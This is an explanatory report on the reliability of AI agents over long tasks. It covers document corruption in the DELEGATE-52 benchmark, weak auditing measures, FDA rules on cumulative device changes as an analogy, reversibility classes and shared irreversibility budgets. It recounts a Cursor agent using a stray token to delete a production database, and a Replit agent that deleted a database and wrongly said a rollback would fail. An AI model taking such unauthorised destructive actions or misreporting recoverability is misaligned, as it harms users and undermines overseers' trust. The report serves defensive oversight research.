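Averaging explains part of the slowdown. Suppose a model never damages half of its documents and loses 11.6% of the remaining content in the other half on every round trip. Its average score after one round trip is 94.2%, the same as Claude 4.6 Opus's. After ten, its average is about 65%, because the undamaged half still scores 100%. If every document lost 5.8% of its remaining content per round trip, the average would be about 55%. DELEGATE-52 has this kind of mixture, with Python near 100% and other fields far below.

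Reusing the same edits also slows the losses. In a separate test on 50 fields, Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 repeat a single pair of edits ten times, and it scored 87.1% at the end. It scored 66.9% when it made varied edits to the same documents. The two scores were within a point of each other after the first round trip. The researchers expect relays made up entirely of different edits to do more damage than their main experiment found. A real assistant that gets a new kind of request every day may therefore lose content faster than the table suggests.

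The losses continued when the researchers extended some relays to 100 interactions. GPT 5.4 fell to 58.7%, and none of the four models tested levelled off.

An early audit also understates how much document length and unneeded files affect the score. Each additional 1,000 tokens of document length lowered GPT 5.4's score by about 0.7 points after two interactions, but by 3.6 after twenty. Removing the unneeded files raised its score by 0.4 points after two interactions and by 6.3 after twenty. A company that tested its assistant on a short file, with no other files present, would learn little about how it performs on a long job with many unneeded files.

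### Sudden losses in single relays

Average scores decline smoothly, but individual relays decline in sudden drops. Laban and colleagues define a *critical failure* as a drop of at least 10 points in one round trip, and these failures account for at least 80% of the total loss for every model. Between them, a document may go through several round trips with almost no damage.

For Claude 4.6 Opus, 13.7% of relays had a critical failure in the first round trip, and 49.7% had at least one by the tenth. That means about 42% of the relays without one at the first audit had one later, so a clean early result is a poor predictor of how a particular document will fare.

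A reviewer could catch much of the damage by comparing each completed round trip with the previous one and rejecting any drop of 10 points or more, even though this resets the baseline each time. The purchasing agent's spending limit was different because no single request stood out. The drops in GPT 5.4's relays totaled 32.7 points on average, and critical failures accounted for 26.4 of those points. The rule would miss the other 6.3 points, and only a comparison with the original would show their total.

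Such a reviewer would need to measure the damage, though, and reading the proposed edit may not be enough. Weaker models mostly delete content, which can make a document visibly shorter, while stronger models mostly keep the content but corrupt it. The researchers separate deletion from corruption by counting items. If a ledger of 100 payments comes back with 95, and the similarity score is 0.75, they attribute 0.05 of the loss to deletion and 0.20 to corruption. Deletion made up 70–73% of the loss for the two weakest models, GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, but only 22–27% for Claude 4.6 Opus and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, so an auditor who only counted items would miss most of the damage done by the stronger models.

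### The choice of measuring instrument

Writing 52 similarity functions takes a lot of work, so Laban and colleagues checked whether a general-purpose measure would do instead. They compared their specialised scores for 9,851 results with several alternatives. Some of these count overlapping text, while others compare meanings using embeddings, which represent a text as a list of numbers. They also asked GPT 5.4 to rate how closely each pair of documents matched, from 0 to 100.

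Of the general measures, GPT 5.4 came closest to the specialised scores, with a rank correlation of 0.634. But the sample included documents that had become much longer or shorter, which are easy for any method to mark down. Among the roughly 4,600 documents whose length had changed by no more than 20%, the correlation fell to 0.474. Squaring these correlations shows that GPT 5.4 captured about 40% of the variance in the specialised scores across the full sample, but only about 22% in these harder cases.

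Text-overlap measures tend to penalise harmless rewording, while embeddings and model judges tend to score damaged documents too highly because the damage leaves them looking much like the originals. An auditor using a model judge would therefore probably miss the kind of damage that leading models cause most often.

These correlations treat the specialised scores as correct, so on their own they cannot show which measure is wrong when two disagree. The deletion checks are a reason to trust the specialised functions, and so is the researchers' manual inspection, which found that low scores matched real losses. The researchers also acknowledge that a parser can miss errors in any aspect of a document it does not read.

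A model reviewer can still be useful when the errors are obvious. *When Do Agents Help?* (2026) tested models at matching classical texts with their English translations. On whole documents, a single request to a model recovered 71.5% of the units, and a multi-step agent recovered 84.3%. Adding an audit raised the agent's result to 92.1% without losing any correct units. The paper's untested explanation is that the agent's errors were large and easy to check against the text. A wrong amount in a ledger of similar-looking payments is harder to spot.

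### The dispute over tools

In the main experiment, the models had to write out the edited files in full. Laban and colleagues also tested four OpenAI models with a simple harness that let them read, write and delete files and run Python code. After 20 interactions, all four scored lower with the harness, by about 6 points on average. GPT 5.4 scored 68.3% with it and 71.5% without it.

The programmer Simon Willison objected to this test in the Hacker News discussion *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*. The harness lacked a command, common in coding agents, for replacing one passage and leaving the rest of a file alone. A model that reads a whole file and writes it all back still copies everything, with the same risk of errors. The models could have made targeted replacements through Python, but they often did not. GPT 5.4 used code for 45% of its edits and wrote files directly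 for 49%, while GPT 4.1 used code for 10%.

The objection limits what the tool test can establish, though nobody in the discussion supplied scores from a better harness. Another commenter on Hacker News, who builds coding tools, doubted that replacement commands are more accurate than full rewrites. Others pointed out that many office workers paste documents into a chatbot, which is closer to the main experiment. One noted that the study has no human baseline, so it cannot show whether a person making the same 20 edits would lose less.

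In Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, the researchers accept part of the criticism. They describe DELEGATE-52 as a stress test and warn against treating their harness as representative of production systems. They say such systems can reduce the damage through repeated checking and domain-specific tools, but give no measurements of how much.

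### Limits and later results

DELEGATE-52 can include only edits that have an exact inverse, which rules out permanent deletions and open-ended requests such as improving the style of a report. Some other edits are reversible only because the model has to keep a separate record. For example, if it reorders the sections of a document, it also saves a list of the original order. In ordinary work, that information might be lost.

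The score also measures only what survives the round trip. A model that returned the ledger untouched both times would score 100% without doing any work, a problem related to restoring appearances before an audit. To see how often models avoided the task, Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 classify 12,409 steps. It judged that models at least partly attempted the edit in 93.8% of steps. The attempt was only partial in 16.7% of all steps. Incomplete edits are probably easier to reverse, so the published scores may be slightly too high.

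Ordinary work has no known correct end state of this kind. After a month of bookkeeping, the ledger should differ from the original, and an auditor who scored it with RS@k would count every new payment as an error. The auditor could instead compare what should not have changed, such as the date, payee and amount of each old payment.

Nobody corrected the documents between steps, so the experiment shows when damage becomes detectable but not how much a person could prevent by auditing after every few edits and restoring an earlier copy. The models also had no conversation with a user who might have noticed a mistake and asked for a repair.

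No DELEGATE-52 scores appear to be public for models released since April 2026. The published scores probably understate what newer models can do, because progress on the test had been fast. GPT 4o (November 2024) scored 14.7% after 20 interactions, and GPT 5.4 (March 2026) scored 71.5%. The closest later evidence comes from *DocOps* (2026), which tested agents with various harnesses on 210 tasks that involved editing documents in their native file formats. The agents did substantially worse on tasks that required tracking a document's state over many steps and preserving its structure. They also repeatedly failed to check that their edits met the task's requirements.

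## US medical device rules on accumulated changes

Manufacturers often change medical devices, for instance to use a cheaper steel or add a warning, whereas the documents in DELEGATE-52 were supposed to come back unchanged. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices in the United States, has been trying since 1976 to define when such changes call for a new review. To decide whether a changed device needs one, its manufacturer compares it with the version the FDA last cleared, so the comparison covers all the small changes made since then. In the review itself, the manufacturer can compare the device with another recent device, whose own maker compared it with an earlier one, so the baseline shifts with each new device.

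### The 510(k) route

Most regulated devices reach the US market through a *510(k)*, a notification the manufacturer sends to FDA before selling the device. The manufacturer must show that the device is *substantially equivalent* to one already legally on the market, its *predicate*. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* describes the two main alternatives. The De Novo route is for low- or moderate-risk devices that have no predicate. High-risk devices need premarket approval, for which the manufacturer must supply evidence of safety and effectiveness.

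A 510(k) clearance means only that FDA considers the device no less safe and effective than its predicate. The predicate may have been cleared the same way, and so on back to a device that was on sale before 28 May 1976. FDA never assessed many of these earlier devices for safety and effectiveness.

### Changes to a cleared device

A manufacturer must submit a new 510(k) before it sells a device with a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", for better or worse, or with a major change in intended use. FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017) explains how to apply this test to everything except software, which has its own guidance. The recommendations are not binding. The manufacturer makes the decision itself, in roughly these steps:

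1. If it intends the change to improve safety or effectiveness significantly, for example by reducing a known risk, it probably needs a new 510(k) whatever the later steps would show.
2. Otherwise, it works out whether the change affects the labeling, the technology and performance, or the materials, and answers a set of questions for each type that applies. Stamping a steel part instead of machining it may alter both the grade of steel and the dimensions, so it counts as two types.
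3. It assesses whether the changed device has any new risks, or significantly different existing ones. If so, it probably needs a new 510(k).
4. If not, it repeats the routine tests it ran on the original design. Unexpected results reopen the question. Good results do not excuse a change that step 3 found could be significant.
5. If no step points to a new 510(k), it records its reasoning and goes ahead.

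In one set of FDA examples, a manufacturer switches a catheter to a new material that it already uses in another cleared catheter. If both materials go through the same processing and the two catheters have the same patient contact and performance specifications, the manufacturer only has to document the change. It needs a new 510(k) if it sterilizes the new material with ethylene oxide but used gamma rays on the old one.

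The manufacturer compares each new version with what FDA calls the "original device", which usually means the version in its most recent 510(k). It assesses simultaneous changes both separately and together, and it must submit a new 510(k) once their cumulative effect crosses the threshold. Suppose it thins a catheter's wall in steps of 2% of the cleared thickness, and a total loss of 8% could significantly affect safety. It can make three such changes without a new 510(k) but needs one for the fourth. If FDA clears the thinner catheter, the manufacturer compares later versions with that one.

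The "original device" is therefore the most recently cleared version, not the first. One of FDA's sample records concerns a headache device that FDA had cleared three times, the second time with new plates and the third with new screws. The manufacturer compares its latest version only with the third cleared version. Each clearance resets the baseline, but more deliberately than in the spending example, because FDA first reviews a submission that should describe the changes since the last clearance. Even so, the change rule never totals the changes across several clearances.

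The manufacturer's record should include:

- the product, the date of the assessment and a description of the device
- the change and the reason for it
- the number of the last 510(k) and a comparison with that version
- the relevant questions from the guidance, the analysis and the conclusion
- supporting documents and a signature

The manufacturer must explain its reasoning clearly enough for an FDA investigator to follow, so ticking yes or no for each question is not enough. The investigator may never ask to see the explanation, but the next 510(k) brings some of the unreviewed changes to FDA's attention. In it, the manufacturer should describe any earlier change to a feature that the first 510(k) would have covered, which includes a reworded warning but not a new resistor on a circuit board. This amounts to a trajectory summary in which the level of detail in the first submission, rather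 than the manufacturer's own view of what matters, determines what may be left out.

The test still depends on judgment. FDA acknowledges that it and manufacturers sometimes interpret "significant" differently. FDA first tried to replace its 1997 guidance in 2011, but manufacturers objected that the draft would greatly increase the number of submissions. Congress withdrew the draft by law in 2012, according to the law firm Sidley (2017).

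### Chains of predicates

The second comparison can lead to a device that is very different from the first one in its chain. *Left to Their Own Devices* calls this *predicate creep* and cites a test that identifies the tissue a tumor came from. FDA cleared the test in 2008 as equivalent to 2005 software that helps diagnose autoimmune disorders. That software's predicate was a 1995 test for illicit drugs. All three used a computer to compare samples with a database.

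DePuy's ASR XL is an artificial hip in which a metal ball moves inside a metal cup. FDA cleared it in July 2008 without a clinical study. The FDA record, which Innolitics reproduces, describes it as an extension of ASR systems that FDA had already cleared. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces its ancestry back more than five decades through 95 devices, including 52 versions of the cup.

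The chain led back to three metal hips from before 1976: the McKee-Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash. All three had gone out of use long before 2008 because so many patients needed repeat surgery, according to RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013). In 2010 the joint registry for England and Wales reported that about 13% of ASR XL patients had also needed repeat surgery within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy recalled the device worldwide that year. *Living with a recalled implant* estimates that 93,000 people had received some type of ASR hip.

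Comparing the ASR XL with the McKee-Farrar, the hip at the start of the chain, would not have solved this, because surgeons had given up that hip. The fault emerged when the ASR XL's results were compared with those of other hips in current use, and in the Australian registry the difference was evident after nine months. An auditor of an AI agent likewise needs a baseline state that somebody has found acceptable, which an old state may never have been.

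The ASR XL also had what Ardaugh and colleagues call a *split predicate*. Its surface, its metal-on-metal joint and its large ball each resembled a feature of some earlier device, but no earlier device had combined all three. Approving the features one at a time could not show how they would perform together. Kurady and colleagues describe the same limit for checks on single steps.

The process also made poor use of evidence about problems with earlier devices. In 2007, the Australian registry reported high rates of repeat surgery for a related product, the ASR resurfacing implant, according to *Framing the failure of medical implants*. The 510(k) for the ASR XL the next year contained no clinical data. The law also required FDA to accept a predicate that its maker had voluntarily recalled, unless FDA or a court had ordered it off the market.

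### Recalls among descendants

Two studies from January 2023 tested whether devices with recalled predicates are more likely to be recalled themselves. Kadakia and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, began with 156 devices that were cleared through the 510(k) route and had Class I recalls between 2017 and 2021. Class I is the most serious kind of recall, used when there is a high probability of harm to health or death. They could identify predicates for 127 of the devices, and 56 of these (44%) had relied on a predicate that also had a Class I recall.

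Of the 156 devices, 104 had served as predicates for 265 later devices. Devices whose predicates had Class I recalls were 6.4 times as likely to have such a recall themselves as devices descended from matched predicates (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

Everhart, Sen and colleagues (2023) studied a much larger group of devices in *Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* and found a weaker link. Of the 35,176 devices that FDA cleared between 2003 and 2018, 11% had a Class I or Class II recall. Citing predicates with ongoing recalls was associated with a 14% higher relative risk of recall, according to FDAnews' *Reforms Needed in FDA's 510(k) Process, Studies Say*. Devices with three or more ongoing recalls among their predicates were 81.2% more likely than average to be recalled, according to MedTech Dive. The two studies' headline figures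 measure different things because they are based on different classes of recall and different comparison groups.

Neither study shows that devices inherited faults from their predicates. Predicates and their descendants tend to be the same kind of product, and some kinds fail more often regardless of which predicates they cite. A company that looks hard for defects may also recall more of its devices in every generation. Matching controls only for the differences that researchers match on. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* similarly cautions that some injuries from mesh implants may have come from poor surgical technique rather than an inherited design flaw.

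Everhart and colleagues also found fewer recalls among devices that cited older predicates. This may be because a long track record makes a predicate a better baseline, but it could equally be because older technology is simpler. Class I recall figures alone would miss the hip implant, since FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall DEPUY ASR XL ACETABULAR CUP SYSTEM* (2011) classifies its recall as less serious.

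### The case for the route

Of the 48,376 devices FDA cleared through the 510(k) route between 2008 and 2023, about 11% had at least one recall, according to *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices*. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* puts the probability of a recall within nine years at 12.6% for 510(k) devices and 32.0% for devices that went through the stricter premarket approval. Premarket approval handles the riskiest products, so its higher recall rate does not show that lighter review makes devices safer, and a recall does not prove that the review was weak.

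Class I recalls are rarer still, affecting 0.9% of 510(k) devices within nine years. Multiplying that rate by the factor of 6.4 that Kadakia and colleagues found gives a rough estimate of 6% for devices with recalled predicates, so the great majority of them would not have a Class I recall.

*Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* cites an estimate that about 4.3% of devices use a recalled predicate, and describes a disagreement over whether the problem undermines the whole approach or only its use for high-risk and complex devices. The estimate seems to support the narrower view better. A chain of comparisons to earlier devices lets manufacturers make modest improvements to a well-understood product without a new trial each time, but it is a poor way to review a hip implant that nobody has tested in its final form.

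### Changes approved in advance

Software that learns from data puts more strain on these rules, because its maker may want to retrain it repeatedly. Congress has therefore allowed FDA to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission for each. Plans are optional. The current guidance for AI-enabled devices is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which replaced a version from December 2024. A plan has three parts:

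- The *description of modifications* lists the planned changes. In the 2024 version, FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The list should give their expected frequency and state whether software will make them automatically, and whether every device will get the same update.
- The *modification protocol* sets out how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, test it against fixed acceptance criteria and release the update.
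- The *impact assessment* covers the benefits and risks of the changes, both individually and cumulatively, as Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* notes.

If an update fails its acceptance criteria, the plan does not cover it, and the manufacturer will probably need a new submission. Departing from the plan generally makes the device illegal to sell, and FDA can seize it or go to court. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that a plan is not "blanket permission" for autonomous learning or new intended uses.

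The baseline stays fixed while the manufacturer works within the plan. In FDA's 2025 webinar *Final Guidance*, an FDA policy analyst said the impact assessment should help show that the device will remain as safe and effective as the version with none of the changes. By law, a manufacturer that cites such a device as a predicate must also compare its own product with the version from before any changes under the plan. Updated versions therefore cannot serve as predicates unless FDA clears them.

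The baseline resets when the manufacturer makes a further change that needs a new submission. In that submission, the manufacturer should summarize the updates it has already made under the plan, but FDA does not intend to re-review whether they were adequate. Once FDA clears the device, the updated version can serve as a predicate, so the new baseline depends largely on the original plan and the manufacturer's own tests.

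An update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, shows a plan in use. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original device. For subgroups of patients, it had to perform no worse than the previous version, within a margin. At the first update, the previous version is the original. If later updates were each compared with the version before, and the margin were 2 percentage points, five updates could lower a subgroup's performance by up to 10 points while every update passed. The fixed overall targets might still be met, because gains for other patients could offset the loss.

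*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) found predetermined change control plans in only 28 of the 168 AI-enabled devices that FDA authorized in 2024, or 16.7%. FDA published its final guidance on the plans only that December, so the figure is a baseline and doesn't show the guidance's effect.

In the same study, 155 AI devices had an identifiable main predicate, and the median age of those predicates was 2.2 years. At that pace, a chain would gain about nine links in 20 years. Of the 141 different predicates, 50 did not use machine learning, so many manufacturers had compared their AI devices with conventional products. Almarie and colleagues classified only the immediate predicates, so the study does not show how far the devices have moved from the start of their chains.

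AI devices can also get worse without anyone changing them, for example when a hospital's patients or scanners change. FDA had authorized more than 1,500 AI-enabled devices by June 2026, and manufacturers generally lock the software after authorization, according to *AEGIS*. Gradual decline is not a reportable event, so FDA's adverse event database cannot capture it. A rule that triggers an assessment only when the manufacturer changes the device will miss this drift.

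### Applying the rules to an agent

The change rule would translate fairly directly to agents. After each action, the harness could compare the current state with the last state a person reviewed as a whole, and stop the agent when the total difference exceeds a limit. The reviewer would then receive a list of the smaller, unreviewed changes, and a fixed rule would set what the list must include.

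A company could use something like a change control plan to approve an agent's actions in advance, with stricter limits than the Codex option to allow one type of action for the rest of a session. For example, it could let a bookkeeping agent recategorize payments if every amount and date stayed the same and no category's total moved by more than 1% from its level at the start of the month. The first condition is an acceptance test for each action, and the second limits the actions' combined effect. Such a plan only works for actions that the company can specify beforehand, and avoiding that work is much of the reason for using an agent.

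Device review is much slower than an agent's work. The 510(k) devices in the study by Almarie and colleagues took a median of 151 days from submission to clearance, while an agent can take hundreds of actions in a day. Software would therefore have to do most of the comparing, using a measure of significance precise enough to apply without engineers like those who assess a catheter. A shared folder also usually lacks specifications like those that define what FDA has cleared for a device.

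FDA can let manufacturers judge their own changes because each is an identifiable company that signs its records, must show them to investigators, and can lose the right to sell its product. None of this applies to an agent that judges whether its own changes are significant. The company using the agent could take responsibility for those judgments, but the model and the harness may come from other companies, so a contract would have to specify what each company is responsible for.

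The hip registries could also compare thousands of patients who had received different implants for the same condition, an advantage that an auditor of agents will often lack. When an agent spends a month reorganizing one company's accounts, there is no comparison group, so the auditor has to decide what a good result would have looked like.

Even the registries found the problem only after surgeons had implanted the hips. A recall could stop further sales, but patients whose implants failed faced "a second, third or fourth hip operation", as Redberg said in UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013).

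## Reversibility classes and budgets for irreversible actions

A limit on irreversible actions only works if someone can tell beforehand which actions are irreversible. An action's name often isn't enough to tell, because the same request may be easy to undo in one deployment and impossible in another.

In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. It ran into a credential problem and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. The founder, Jer Crane, recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent found an access token in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it also gave permission to delete volumes. In nine seconds, a single request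 deleted the production database and its backups, which were stored on the same volume. The newest backup Crane could still use was three months old.

The incident happened on Friday 24 April. Crane places it the day after a Railway announcement of 23 April, and the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page also gives the 24th. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, implies the 25th, the day Crane published the account.

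Railway, which had kept separate disaster backups off-site, restored the data that Sunday, within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that anyone who deleted a volume through the company's dashboard had 48 hours to undo the deletion. The agent had used the API, the interface for other programs, which deleted volumes at once. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer had lost a volume through the API and asked for help in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026). A Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API. *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced this change on 1 May. The company also began delaying the deletion of backups.

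At PocketOS, one bad action that nobody had approved did all the damage, so this is not a case of incremental drift. It does show that recoverability depends on the deployment. Whether PocketOS could get its data back depended on which interface the agent used, where Railway kept its copies, and whether Railway's staff would help.

An agent's report of whether an action can be reversed may be wrong. When an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a production database in July 2025, it told the user, Lemkin, that a rollback would not work. Lemkin then recovered the data manually, according to Fortune (2025).

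### Five classes of action

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) propose writing down what recovery would take for each tool before an agent uses it. They sort actions into five classes and suggest a policy for each.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the action changes nothing outside the agent | Act |
| R1, restorable | Putting back the exact earlier state | Act, then notify |
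| R2, compensable | A known further action that leads to an acceptable equivalent at a bounded cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery or compensation is possible | Never act without explicit authorization |

An action belongs in R1 only if there is a full record of the earlier state, whoever the agent acts for can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state. PocketOS could not meet the second condition because only Railway's staff could reach the off-site copies. The 48-hour delay removes that obstacle. A deletion that takes a service offline may still belong in R3, because that class also covers changes to availability, access and credentials.

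The classes don't measure how serious an action is. An R2 action can do a lot of harm before anyone compensates for it. The classes also depend on what people declare about each tool, whereas relative reachability measures lost options using a model of the world.

The classifier, a program that doesn't use a language model, assigns the class. It looks the tool up in a registry of 536 tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools. Each tool has a base class that reflects its broadest effect, and rules can lower the class for particular inputs. For example, a file-editing tool run in preview mode changes nothing, so it counts as R0. If no rule matches, the base class stands. A tool missing from the registry counts as R4 unless a trusted description of it supports a lower class.

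A second program, the gate, pauses the agent and requests approval for any action in R2 to R4. For R0 and R1, the user's existing permission settings apply. The company running the agent can lower an action to R1 by having its own software save the earlier state first. If the save fails, the action returns to its original class.

Nearly all of this concerns one action at a time, but one rule depends on the trajectory. Once the agent has read any data during a session, a call that could send data elsewhere counts as R4, unless every destination is on an approved list. Reading a customer file and posting to a web address may each be harmless, but together they can leak the file.

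### How far to trust the labels

MCP already lets tool makers attach hints to a tool, such as whether it only reads data, can destroy data, or deals with outside systems. The hints don't cover how to undo an action, and the MCP specification warns against trusting them unless their source is trusted. Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints into reversibility classes and compared those classes with the registry. The translation cannot produce R2 because no hint describes compensation.

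The hints and the registry gave different classes to 118 (24.5%) of the 481 tools that could be compared. For 61 of those, the difference changed whether the gate would request approval. The hints would have let 20 tools run that the registry held back, and would have held back 41 that the registry let run.

These disagreements don't show which label is right, and the registry's labels are drafts written with AI help. Sufi reviewed 150 of them, mostly by approving batches of ratings that an AI had proposed, and gave 148 a class. Of those, 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher and six were lower. Agreement was lowest in R1, the restorable class, where Sufi left one of the registry's 31 tools and moved the other 30 higher. The gate requests approval from R2 upwards, so an agent governed by the registry could use those 30 tools without the approval that Sufi's ratings would require.

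Waghmare and Sufi also replayed 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to see where the gate would have intervened. In 29 of the runs, they could link a successful attack to a particular action. The gate would have stopped the agent at that action in all 29, compared with 18 for a simple rule requiring approval for every action that changes something. All 11 extra cases came from treating a visit to a web page as a way to leak data.

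The gate did not reduce the number of interruptions compared with the simple rule. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, the gate would have requested approval 1,904 times and the simple rule 1,895 times, or about 1.6 times per run each. Because the runs were recordings, they don't show what a person would have answered or what the agent would have done next.

### Undo commands that lost later work

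The same paper tests whether undo commands restore what they should. In one test, an agent edited a file, a colleague then edited a different paragraph, and somebody restored the copy saved before the agent's edit. The restored file matched that copy exactly, so the colleague's work was lost. This happened with all four versions of the file. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version, removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's. When the agent and the colleague had changed the same line, the merge stopped and left the decision to a person.

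Databases had the same problem. An agent created a table, somebody else added a row to it, and the undo command deleted the table and the row with it. An auditor who compared the database with its original baseline would have found no difference, even though someone had lost data.

In Git, a system that records versions of code, the documented way to undo an agent's latest commit (a saved set of changes) is to step back by one. If a colleague has added a commit in the meantime, this removes the colleague's commit from the branch and leaves the agent's in place. Checking first that the agent's commit was still the latest prevented this. Even when no colleague had added a commit, undoing one that the agent had made halfway through a merge restored the files but not Git's record that a merge was in progress.

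Whether unsaved text could be recovered after closing a browser tab depended on the browser and the web page. Reopening the tab restored text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a rich-text editor was lost in all three browsers.

These cases show that a reversibility class assigned before an action can be wrong by the time someone wants to undo it. For example, an edit that was restorable when it was made may be much harder to undo after colleagues have built on it. Waghmare and Sufi chose the cases to probe particular claims, so the results do not measure how often undo fails in practice.

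### Rolling back only what conflicts

A person may also want to undo an agent's work because they have changed their mind. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, study agents that receive new instructions partway through a task. They use four classes:

- *Idempotent* actions, such as reading a file, do not change the outside world. (Engineers normally use the word more broadly, for any action that has the same effect done twice as done once.)
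- *Reversible* actions have an exact inverse, as when the agent creates a file and can delete it.
- *Compensable* actions have no exact inverse, but a further action can make the result acceptable, such as cancelling a ticket for a fee.
- *Irreversible* actions have no compensation, or only one that costs too much.

These correspond roughly to R0, R1, R2 and R4. R3 has no separate class, so an action that needs another person's help must count as either compensable or irreversible.

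Zhai and colleagues also define a *reversibility ratio* for a task:

ρ = (number of idempotent or reversible tools) / (number of tools available)

If six of an agent's eight tools are idempotent or reversible, ρ is 0.75. The ratio is easy to work out before the task begins, but it describes the agent's tools rather than what the agent does with them. The paper concludes from the ratio that a trajectory of n actions will contain, on average, at least (1 − ρ)n actions that carry an unavoidable cost if they conflict with a new instruction. That does not follow in general. An agent with one tool for reading files and another for sending emails has a ρ of 0.5, so the formula predicts an average of at least 50 such actions in a trajectory of 100. If the agent reads 99 files and sends one email, it takes only one such action. The ratio also gives the same weight to a tool that can spend $5 and one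 that can spend $5 million.

The paper's method for undoing work is more useful. When a new instruction arrives, the harness returns to the step before the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with it. The harness undoes or compensates for the later steps, and the agent plans again from there. In one test, the user changed an indoor dinner to an outdoor barbecue. The agent kept eight steps, compensated for one and made a new plan.

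Zhai and colleagues compared rolling back to the earliest conflict with undoing everything and starting again. Over 144 runs of each method with the model DeepSeek-V3, rolling back discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps, while restarting discarded 11.41. Another model scored the results from 1 to 5, and the averages were close (3.07 and 3.17). Rolling back used more tokens, about 137,000 per run against 117,000. The tools were simulated, so none of the compensating actions could fail the way a real refund request might.

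Few working systems could carry out such a rollback. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) calls rollback the rarest capability in agents with persistent memory, and finds that undoing effects outside the agent's own records is rarer still. One reason is that a system can trace what a decision led to only if it recorded those effects at the time. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes an interface that, before the user confirms a rollback, lists the effects it cannot undo, so that the user does not expect a complete one.

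### A budget shared by many agents

Classifying each action correctly does not limit the total loss from many actions. A company might let each of its agents make refundable purchases of up to $50,000, and fifty agents could each make a qualifying purchase on the same morning. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026) propose keeping a running total of the losses that would remain after all possible recovery.

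Each *principal*, the party on whose behalf agents act, has an account with a limit for a set period, such as a trading day. The accounts are nested, so that an action by one agent also counts against the workflow it belongs to and the company that owns the workflow. An action goes through these steps:

1. The agent proposes an action, such as placing an order.
2. Trusted software outside the agent's control works out what type of action it is from the tool and the request. It ignores any label the agent supplies. If it cannot tell, it uses the most expensive type that fits.
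3. The software sets a charge. This is the loss that the company should expect not to exceed, at a chosen level of confidence, after refunds and other remedies.
4. It adds the charge to what is already on each account. If any account would go over its limit, it refuses the action.
5. Otherwise, it reserves the charge on every account and lets the action proceed. The charge becomes final when the action does. If the agent cancels, or a compensating action succeeds, the account gets the amount back.

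If a refused action is still worth taking, an authorized person can approve it under a separate, recorded exception that leaves the ordinary limit unchanged.

In the paper's main example, the company can tolerate a loss of $250,000 and recovers 75% of a purchase on average. Recovery varies, so the software charges 52% of the purchase price, which covers the loss 95% of the time. The charge for a $50,000 order is therefore $26,000. Nine such orders bring the total to $234,000, and the software refuses the tenth because it would take the total to $260,000.

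Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested this in 300 runs of a simulation with 50 purchasing agents. Each agent had a limit of $50,000 per order and a limit on how often it could buy. At each of a run's 1,000 time steps, an agent normally had a 0.05% chance of proposing a purchase. A supplier's price alert raised the chance to 5% for 50 steps, so many agents tried to buy at about the same time.

With only the limits on each agent, the checks approved every purchase, and losses exceeded the tolerated $250,000 in all 300 runs, averaging 2.4 times that amount. With the shared budget, losses always stayed within it and averaged 0.48 times the tolerated amount.

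The paper's most striking figure is an overspend of 48 times the limit with 1,000 agents. The tolerated loss stayed at $250,000 while the number of agents grew from 50 to 1,000, so the overspend grew twentyfold, from 2.4 to 48 times the limit. This shows that limits on individual agents don't stop the total from growing with the number of agents. It doesn't predict what a real company would lose, since a company with 1,000 purchasing agents would probably tolerate a larger loss than one with 50.

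A simpler safeguard is to stop all the agents once observed losses reach the limit. In the simulation, losses under this rule reached 1.03 times the limit when the system detected them instantly, but 2.2 times when it detected them 50 steps late. The shared budget avoids this delay because the software charges it before each action takes effect.

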